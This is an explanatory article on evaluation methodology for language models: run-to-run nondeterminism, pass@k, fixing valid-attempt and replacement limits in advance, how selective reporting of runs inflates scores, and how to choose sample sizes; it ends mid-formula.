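# How many times to run a language model evaluation: fixing the number of valid attempts, limiting replacements and preventing selective reporting

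## What an attempt-count policy is and why repeated runs need one

An attempt-count policy is a set of rules, written before a language model evaluation begins, that fixes how many times the model will do each task and which runs will count towards its score. An evaluation gives the model a task, such as repairing a bug in a program or answering an exam question, and grades the result. The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so evaluators often run each task several times and average the scores.

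An evaluator who runs a task repeatedly has to decide when it has had enough runs and what to do about a run in which the test machine crashed. Making these decisions after seeing the results can push the score up or down, perhaps unintentionally. An attempt-count policy sets three numbers beforehand: how many valid runs each task needs, how many spoiled runs the evaluator may replace, and how many runs may take place in total.

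### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. This is sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draw spreads. If token *i* has score *y<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

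$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and a more than 99% chance at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

Each new token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so one different token can change everything after it. The effect is large for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same programming task, adding a method to a class in the web framework Django. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, but at the 94th, one went on to "search for" the class and the other to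 "check" the source code. The first run then looked only in a file whose location it had assumed, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

### Why temperature zero does not end the variation

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested whether greedy decoding gives the same text every time, as it should in theory. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst of ten runs, and none of the models had repeatable accuracy on all eight sets. On college mathematics, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on only half of the questions, and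 it didn't write the same text all ten times on any question.

The same study also reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance. The "best" total counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the "worst" total counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. The 70% figure is easy to misread because both totals combine results from different runs. The gap between real runs is the 15%.

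The models in that study are old now, but the cause seems to lie mostly in how companies serve models to many users at once. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 8B on their own machines, without the usual optimisations for speed, its results were deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from September 2025, explains the mechanism. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself before adding 0.1. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A user who sends the same request twice may therefore get slightly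 different token scores, which is enough to change the ranking of two tokens that are nearly tied.

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines prompted a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer changed the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two repaired versions, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software.

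Hardware also affects scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the number and type of chips and the batch size could by themselves change a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% under greedy decoding. The numerical noise persists at higher temperatures, where it adds to the randomness of sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this noise hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and has the most effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, whose selection is already uncertain.

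Hosting the model privately, on repaired software, seems to avoid these problems only partly. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) repeatedly asked language models to rank the same candidate answers. This setup reduced disagreement between identical requests while the server was quiet. Under many simultaneous requests, however, disagreement rose 8.4-fold, to about the level of shared commercial services.

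Some commercial models don't let the evaluator set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set it either. Average results can be stable across runs even when results on individual tasks vary considerably. In that study, three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 software requirements all had success rates close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

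For one model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, setting the temperature to 0 moved the typical point of divergence between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th. But agents' runs are thousands of tokens long, and scores on the whole benchmark still varied from run to run at temperature 0.

### When the test environment varies

An agent's test results also depend on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building a Linux kernel. In the company's first set-up, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers that held the test environments, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability. The score was also 6 percentage points higher with no memory or processor limits than with the strictest ones. The engineers noticed that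 pass rates shifted with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly in heavy traffic, though they did not measure this. The environment can also change permanently over months. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the same benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software* and list drift among the defects of agent tests, because outside software that the tasks depend on changes after release.

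Random draws and rounding are part of how the model performs in use, so the evaluator wants to average over them by repeating runs. But a container that crashes before the agent has finished gives no information about whether the agent would have succeeded. Counting the crash as a failure would lower the score for no good reason, so the evaluator needs a way to set that run aside and repeat it. This permission can be abused, because a disappointing run can look faulty to someone who hoped for a better result.

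### Attempts, cells and success rates

An attempt is one complete execution of a task by a model from a fresh start. A run is an attempt from the moment it launches, even if it crashes a second later. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A fresh start means that nothing carries over from earlier attempts. In *ThunderSync* (2026), for example, every attempt resets the environment and the agent's history so that earlier attempts can't provide hints.

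A cell is one combination of model, task and condition, and the evaluator makes several attempts at each cell. Testing two models on 100 tasks, with and without web access, gives 400 cells.

A valid attempt tests the model as intended and receives a score whether the model succeeds or fails. An attempt is invalid, and receives no score, if a cause outside the model spoiled it under a rule written beforehand. Drawing the line takes some care, but wrong answers, refusals and exhausted time budgets usually count as valid failures, while a broken server usually makes an attempt invalid.

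The most common score is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a cell has *m* valid attempts and *c* of them are successes, the standard estimate, which Bjarnason and colleagues also use, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. With five attempts and three successes, pass@1 is 3/5, or 60%. For pass@2, one of the ten possible pairs contains only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Evaluators average these figures over all tasks to score a whole benchmark. On a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for the same model, DeepSWE-preview. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes pass@5 for pass@1 will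 badly overrate the model.

### Five valid attempts, two replacements, seven in all

Suppose an evaluator writes down the following policy. Each cell needs five valid attempts; this is the valid-attempt target, N = 5. The evaluator may replace at most two invalid attempts in a cell; this is the replacement cap, R = 2. And no cell may have more than seven attempts of any kind; this is the absolute attempt limit, A = 7. In one cell, the third attempt dies when a server crashes:

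| Attempt | What happened | Status | Valid attempts so far | Replacements used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model solved the task | Valid, success | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Model's solution was wrong | Valid, failure | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Server crashed midway | Invalid | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Replacement for attempt 3; solution was wrong | Valid, failure | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Model solved the task | Valid, success | 4 | 1 |
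| 6 | Model solved the task | Valid, success | 5 | 1 |

The cell now has its five valid attempts, so the evaluator stops. Three of the five succeeded, which gives a pass@1 estimate of 60%. Attempt 3, which crashed, stays in the records but is left out of the score. Counting it as a failure would have given three out of six, or 50%. The replacement attempt also failed, and that failure counts, because the crash only justified running another attempt, whatever its result. The evaluator has one replacement left but may use it only to replace another invalid attempt, not to try for a fourth success.

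With N fixed, evaluators no longer decide when a cell has enough results. Fixing R means they also don't decide how many times to declare an attempt invalid and try again, and fixing A means they don't decide whether to launch another attempt, whatever the reason.

In this example A equals N plus R, so an evaluator who counts replacements correctly will never exceed seven attempts. The limit is still useful because anyone can check it by counting launches, without judging which attempts were valid. If three of the seven attempts had been invalid, the cell would have had only four valid ones, and the evaluator would have had to report it as incomplete instead of launching an eighth.

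### Where the rules come from

This three-number policy is not an established standard. It puts together rules that research teams have published separately, and in somewhat different forms.

The benchmark *Async-RBench* (2026) fixes the number of valid attempts. Each agent does 200 tasks three times in each of two modes, and each planned run contributes exactly one valid score. The evaluators rerun an attempt only after a documented infrastructure fault, and they never pick the best of several valid attempts.

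*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest model for the replacement cap. It tested agents on office software whose records change mid-task. The team decides whether a run is valid before considering whether it succeeded. Replacements can come only from a reserve that the team registered in advance, two per cell and six per block of the study. Each cell needed a single counted run, so a reserve of two was generous compared with the example above. *CheckerBench* (2026) likewise allows at most two additional attempts after an infrastructure failure, and a successful repeat cannot replace a failed one.

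Zhu and Zhang set a hard cap on model calls for a whole experiment rather than for each cell. They planned 3,312 calls and allowed 3,632, which left 320 to spare. The software counted each call against the cap before sending it, including retries and failed transmissions, so the experiment could not exceed the cap by accident.

A limit on attempts sometimes leaves a result missing. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) had 15 cells, each of which needed one valid run. In one cell, the original run was invalid, and four reruns then failed on the same software deadlock despite three attempted repairs. The paper reported that cell as missing. The stopping rule was set before the last rerun but after the earlier failures were known, so it was a weaker commitment than a limit set before the first attempt.

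## How choosing among runs inflates a score

When an evaluator runs a benchmark five times, good and bad luck largely cancel in the average score. The highest score comes from the luckiest run, so a reader who takes it as typical will expect too much of the model, even if nobody has falsified anything.

### Ways of selecting runs

The simplest way to inflate a score is to run the whole benchmark several times and report the best result. An evaluator can get some of the same gain from two runs, by keeping the first if it looks good and otherwise calling it a test of the set-up and reporting the second. Suppose "looks good" means above the model's true average, and the noise is normally distributed. Half the time, the evaluator keeps a first run that is on average 0.8 standard deviations too high. The other half, they report a second run, which is right on average. The reported score is therefore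 0.4 standard deviations too high on average, and the evaluator can truthfully say it comes from a single run.

Selection can also happen within a run, on individual cells. The evaluator reruns failures that look unlucky and keeps any success that results. Successes are not rerun, so the score can rise but not fall. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, rerunning 30 failures and turning six of them into successes adds 1.2 percentage points.

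Someone who has all the runs can still choose how to summarise them after seeing the result each method gives. A developer might report the best run for its own model and the average for a competitor's. Both figures would be accurate, but the comparison would favour the developer's model even if the two were equally good.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list more than 40 practices that undermine published results but fall short of fraud. They sort these practices into contamination (such as test questions leaking into the training data), cherry-picking and misreporting. Choosing among runs is cherry-picking, and hiding the discarded runs is arguably also misreporting. Relabelling failures as invalid and stopping when the score looks good are related practices that bias a score in other ways.

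### How much scores vary from run to run

The gain from choosing among runs depends on how much scores vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues reported in real software projects, with automated tests to grade the repairs. They paired three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, the software through which a model runs commands and reads their output. They ran each of the six pairs ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

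In each set-up, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across set-ups, with a median of 1.5. Scores varied no less at temperature 0, where the standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points. The paper's abstract reports a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of about half of the set-ups.

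### How far the best run lies above the average

With two runs, the calculation is short. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, that distance averages 2σ/√π, so the better run lies σ/√π, or 0.56σ, above the true mean. For *k* runs, the expected gain in standard deviations is

$$E_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

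Here φ(*x*) is the normal density at *x*, and Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> is the probability that all the other runs fall below *x*. The factor *k* appears because any of the *k* runs could be the best.

| Runs to choose from | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain in points if the standard deviation is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
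| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

The first few extra runs add more per run than later ones. Going from one run to five adds 1.7 points, and the next 45 runs together add about the same amount.

Whether real noise is close enough to normal is an empirical matter. Bjarnason and colleagues applied a normality test to their twelve groups of ten runs and eleven passed, though a test on ten numbers will only catch gross departures. Their scores also allow a direct comparison. These are the six set-ups that used the scaffold R2E-Gym, with the predicted best run calculated as the mean plus 1.54 standard deviations:

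| Model | Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation | Predicted best of ten | Actual best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 26.1% | 26.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 38.0% | 37.8% |

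This check on the shape of the noise gives a good result, but it is not an independent forecast, because the means and standard deviations come from the same ten runs as the maxima.

Suppose two models are equally good, and one developer reports the best of five runs while the other reports its only run. Each of the six runs is equally likely to have the highest score, whatever the shape of the score distribution, so the first developer reports the higher score five times in six, ignoring ties.

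The gain is larger on small benchmarks. If a benchmark has *n* tasks and the model solves task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, independently of the others, the standard deviation of a run's score is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The standard deviation of a score across independent runs can't exceed 2.2 points with 500 tasks, but it can reach 9.1 points with 30, the size of the mathematics test AIME 2024. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models over 20 random seeds on small mathematics benchmarks. The 15-point figure looks too high to be a standard deviation of independent runs and may be a range. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs would be expected to score 7.7 points above the mean.

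In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect in a different area of machine learning, using 2,047 tabular datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. AUC measures classification quality on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect classification scores 1. The inflation disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows.

### Choosing task by task

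Picking the best attempt at each task inflates a score far more than picking the best whole run. DeepSWE-preview's mean score is 34.4%, and the best of five runs would on average be 1.7 points higher. Keeping the best attempt at each task from the same five runs would give its pass@5 of 52.9%, which is 18.5 points above the mean. The largest such gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

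Even a lucky run contains many tasks on which the model was unlucky. Choosing the best attempt at each task removes that bad luck and keeps the good luck. This is a strong reason to set attempt limits per cell, because limiting the evaluator to one run of the benchmark does little good if they can quietly repeat individual tasks.

### How this compares with the gaps between models

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. The table above shows that choosing the best of ten runs is enough to raise an unchanged model's score by that much.

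Many leaderboard gaps are even smaller relative to their uncertainty. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even without correcting for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Those standard errors reflect the choice of test questions, whereas the 1.5 points above reflect reruns on fixed tasks, so the two aren't interchangeable. But when leads are this small, very little selection is needed to reverse a ranking.

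Yang and Chen focus mainly on developers who privately test many variants of a model and submit the best. The table of expected gains overstates what these developers get from luck. Variants trained from the same base model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so much of the luck in their scores is shared. If every pair of variants has correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. In Yang and Chen's illustrative calculations, choosing among 27 related variants required the same extra margin for a lead as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones. Repeat runs of a single model on fixed tasks don't have this correlation if each run starts afresh, so the table applies to them in full.

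### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found that some developers were testing several unreleased variants at once under anonymous names and were free to publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the vision leaderboard, and Google had 10. According to the paper's conference abstract, which doesn't name the company, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

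Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of the company's Aya-Vision-8B to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulated gains are less reliable. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected in its published reply that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. Arena added that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since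 March 2024 and was open to every developer.

The last point doesn't help Arena much. Identical models would be expected to have overlapping margins, and a developer with many entries can exploit the noise those margins reflect. If the published margins of roughly ±21 points are the usual 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then be rated about 17 points too high on average.

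Arena argues more convincingly that the bias fades as new votes come in. The luck that got a variant chosen affects only the old votes. A rating that used only votes cast after the choice would have no selection bias, and one that pooled equal numbers of old and new votes would keep about half of it. On a fixed benchmark, the bias remains unless the evaluator runs the chosen model again and reports the new result.

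Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants before release and to withdraw them. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived. Once testing of a publicly released model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time.

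Llama 4's score raised another issue besides luck. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Collecting new votes would not fix this, because people would still be voting on the customised model.

### Correcting for the winner's curse

When a candidate is chosen for its high score, that score tends to overstate its quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for a common case, in which a developer tries many prompts or small programs around a model and reports the highest score. Once the search is over, the method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of candidates and takes a set of questions that the search never used. It splits these questions at random into two halves, uses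 one half to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and scores the weighted mix on the other half. Keeping the two halves separate within each split is the essential step. SIREN repeats this over ten splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both the choice and the scoring.

The researchers tried this with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best candidate's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it.

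Most of that difference comes from the choice of reference value rather than luck. The reference value is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted mix, and the weighting is mild: a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The mix is therefore close to an average over the shortlist, and a prompt that really is better than its rivals will beat it on new questions too. Xu and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with how well whatever that method would deploy performed on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the simple maximum and 0.24 for SIREN. In their simulations, where they knew the true quality of every candidate, the best candidate's score became more inflated as the number of candidates grew.

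SIREN deals with candidates that may truly differ in quality, so there is some reason to look for the best one. But five runs of the same model with the same prompt differ only by chance, so averaging all five is the only correction needed.

### A favourable score can be a low one

A developer usually wants a high score on a coding benchmark. On a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, the same developer may prefer a low score, because a high one could delay the release or oblige the company to add safeguards. The lowest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, as far as the highest is above it.

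The choice of measure can matter even more. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts has a pass@1 of 10%, but someone who can try five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who chooses which figure to report after seeing both can use the lower one to make the model look safer or the higher one to make it look more capable.

Evaluators differ in which result they want. A company that sells a safety filter gains from a high rate of successful attacks without the filter and a low rate with it. A researcher who wants to publish a warning may welcome an alarming result. A rule that only guards against scores that are too high would miss cases where the evaluator wants a low one. The number of attempts and the way of combining them should therefore be the same whichever result the evaluator hopes for.

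### Deceit and self-deception

Some evaluators knowingly report their best run, but probably more do it without noticing. After a disappointing score, they look through the logs for a cause and find a slow server or a strange error message, since long agent runs are rarely free of oddities. They fix the problem and run again. They wouldn't have opened the logs if the score had been good. Each step is reasonable, and the evaluator may believe that only the second run was a proper test.

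Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, found some evidence of this kind of drift in the choice of prompts. They ran six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on eleven tasks with about 40 plausible prompts per task. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median over those prompts. But models in the BGE family had published scores far below the usual range on several tasks. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that the inflation need not be intentional, because a developer may report results from the prompt that worked best during development.

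Reporting the best of five runs inflates the score by 1.16 standard deviations on average, whether the evaluator chose that run cynically or in good faith, and a reader who sees only the published number can't tell which. A rule fixed in advance therefore helps honest evaluators too, because without one they would have to judge their own impartiality after seeing the score.

### Best-of-k reported openly

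Reporting the best of several attempts is legitimate if the report discloses it. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who lets an agent try five times and keeps the version that passes the tests. If the agent needs to work every time, a stricter measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass^5 of 15.5%, less than half its pass@1.

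An evaluator reports such a figure honestly by stating the value of *k*, using the same *k* for every task and every model in the comparison, and choosing the measure before seeing the results. For pass@5, the benchmark's grader picks the winning attempt, and a user without such a grader may not be able to tell which attempt to keep.

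## Choosing the number of valid attempts in advance

The target number of valid attempts, N, depends on what the evaluator wants to know: how often the model succeeds, whether it succeeds at least once in several tries, or whether it succeeds every time.

### Average success, one success or success every time

One attempt per task is enough for an unbiased estimate of average success, and further attempts make it more precise. Estimating pass@k requires at least *k* valid attempts per task and preferably more. A task with the 10% success rate from the earlier example has a pass@5 of 41%. With five attempts, the pass@5 estimate for this task can only be 0% or 100%, and its standard deviation is 49 percentage points. Ten attempts reduce that to 33 points. The estimate of the task's average success has a standard deviation of only 13 points after five attempts.

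In *Don't Pass@𝑘*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues simulated models with known success rates to see how this noise affects rankings. Ranking by average success reached the correct order after fewer attempts than ranking by pass@k. They found the same on four sets of competition mathematics problems, though that comparison favours the average because their reference ranking was based on average success over many attempts. Average success is therefore better for ranking models, and pass@k is worth its extra attempts when one success is enough.

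Claims that a model succeeds every time also need a large N. With five attempts per cell, a model that succeeds only 55% of the time will still succeed on all five in about one cell out of 20.

### Two sources of error

A benchmark score is uncertain because a different set of tasks would have been harder or easier, and because the model might do better or worse on another attempt at the same tasks. With M tasks and N valid attempts at each, the variance of the mean score is

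$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MN}$$

If the model solves task *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the between-task variance σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* across tasks, and the within-task variance σ<sub>w</sub>² is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding attempts per task reduces only the within-task term.

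Suppose there are 100 tasks, with a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Valid attempts per task | Claim about similar tasks in general | Claim about these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Going from five attempts to ten barely reduces the error in a claim about tasks in general, and even unlimited attempts would leave an error of 3.9 points. If the claim is only about these 100 tasks, the between-task term drops out and the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/√N.

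*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company checking that an agent still handles the same 100 jobs after an update needs to measure benchmark accuracy, while a claim that a model is good at programming is about generalized accuracy.

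### Why five attempts at a task are not five tasks

Five attempts at each of 100 tasks produce 500 results. Treating these results as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but the correct figure is 4.1 points for a claim about tasks in general and 1.4 points for a claim about these 100 tasks. Attempts at the same task share its difficulty, so repeating a task provides little information about how the model would do on other tasks.

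In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this mistake by running 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts. Pooling all the attempts made the 95% interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set of 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

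Even *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which contains the two-part variance formula above, mistakenly recommends the pooled formula for confidence intervals.

Tasks can depend on one another too. *Contain, Conform, Compare* (Nguyen, 2026) tested small coding agents on bug reports from public software projects, where tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. One modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 attempts, compared with 97 for the original agent on the same 128 tasks. That gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation of run-to-run noise, so the modified agent was very probably better on those tasks. But a test that treated the 19 projects as the independent units gave a p-value of 0.04, above the limit of 0.025 set in advance. More attempts at the same tasks would have helped little, because the doubt was whether the gain would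 carry over to other projects.

### More attempts or more tasks

Repeating an evaluation can be expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which argues for adaptive sample sizes, gives a figure of a million model calls for a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 test items each, repeated five times.

For a claim about tasks in general, adding new tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones, if the total number of attempts is fixed. With the variances above, one attempt at each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 points for five attempts at each of 100 tasks.

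Zhou and colleagues found that repeating each problem without limit could narrow a confidence interval by at most 23% for the most variable model on their benchmark and 14% for the median model. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five, which left little variation to average out. They advise running a pilot with two or three attempts per problem and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

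This assumes that more problems are available at a reasonable price. A new task may need an expert to write it and someone else to check it. If a new task costs *c<sub>t</sub>* and an attempt costs *c<sub>a</sub>*, a benchmark of M tasks costs M(*c<sub>t</sub>* + N*c<sub>a</sub>*). The number of attempts per task that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_t}{c_a}}$$

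With the variances in the example, five attempts per task is best if a new task costs about 38 times as much as an attempt. On the LeetCode problems, where attempts varied less, a new task would have to cost 73 to 88 times as much, depending on how one averages over the models.

An evaluator who has used every task in an existing benchmark can still repeat attempts or reword the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested a plan for the question set MMLU that added questions until they ran out and then added prompt wordings. The plan roughly halved the error. Rewording the prompt only makes sense if the evaluator's claim isn't about one particular prompt.

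The 23% limit also shouldn't be carried over to other kinds of test. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3 and problems that a model answers in a single response. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. *EVA-Bench* (2026) measured voice agents on 213 scenarios with five attempts at each. The between-task share of the variance was much lower in some of these tests, which leaves more for repetition to remove:

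| Test | Between-task share of variance | Most that repetition can narrow an interval |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 59–95% | 2–23% |
| GAIA (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 30–77% | 12–45% |
| Task completion by voice agents (*EVA-Bench*) | 27–31% | 44–48% |

The values in the last column for GAIA and the voice agents come from the variance formula. Some of the variation on GAIA may have come from faulty infrastructure, because Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers.

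### How quickly rankings and scores settle

Repetition helps more with ranking models than with estimating their scores. When two models do the same tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels out of the comparison because both models face the same hard ones. Run-to-run noise, which repetition reduces, then makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in two languages and with two prompt styles. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ranking from a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, although averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%.

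These figures probably make two runs look better than they are, because the reference ranking included the same runs. The test for a reversal was also strict, since a swap in any one of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models counted, even if the two models were nearly equal. A second attempt still seems well worth making if the evaluator intends to publish a ranking.

In a joint test of agents, national AI institutes studied how the number of attempts affected uncertainty in the results (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Two models attempted hacking exercises from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode CTF. The uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, with no significant further reduction at ten attempts.

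The variance formula predicts a plateau like this for claims about tasks in general. For a fixed set of tasks, however, attempts six to ten should cut the standard error by a further 29%. On Intercode, one model both succeeded and failed on 45 of 79 tasks, and the other did so on 39, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what either could do. The report suggests that future exercises consider pass@k.

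### How small a difference the evaluation can detect

If the purpose is to compare two models on a fixed set of tasks, the evaluator can calculate N from the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

$$N = \frac{2\sigma_w^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{M\delta^2}$$

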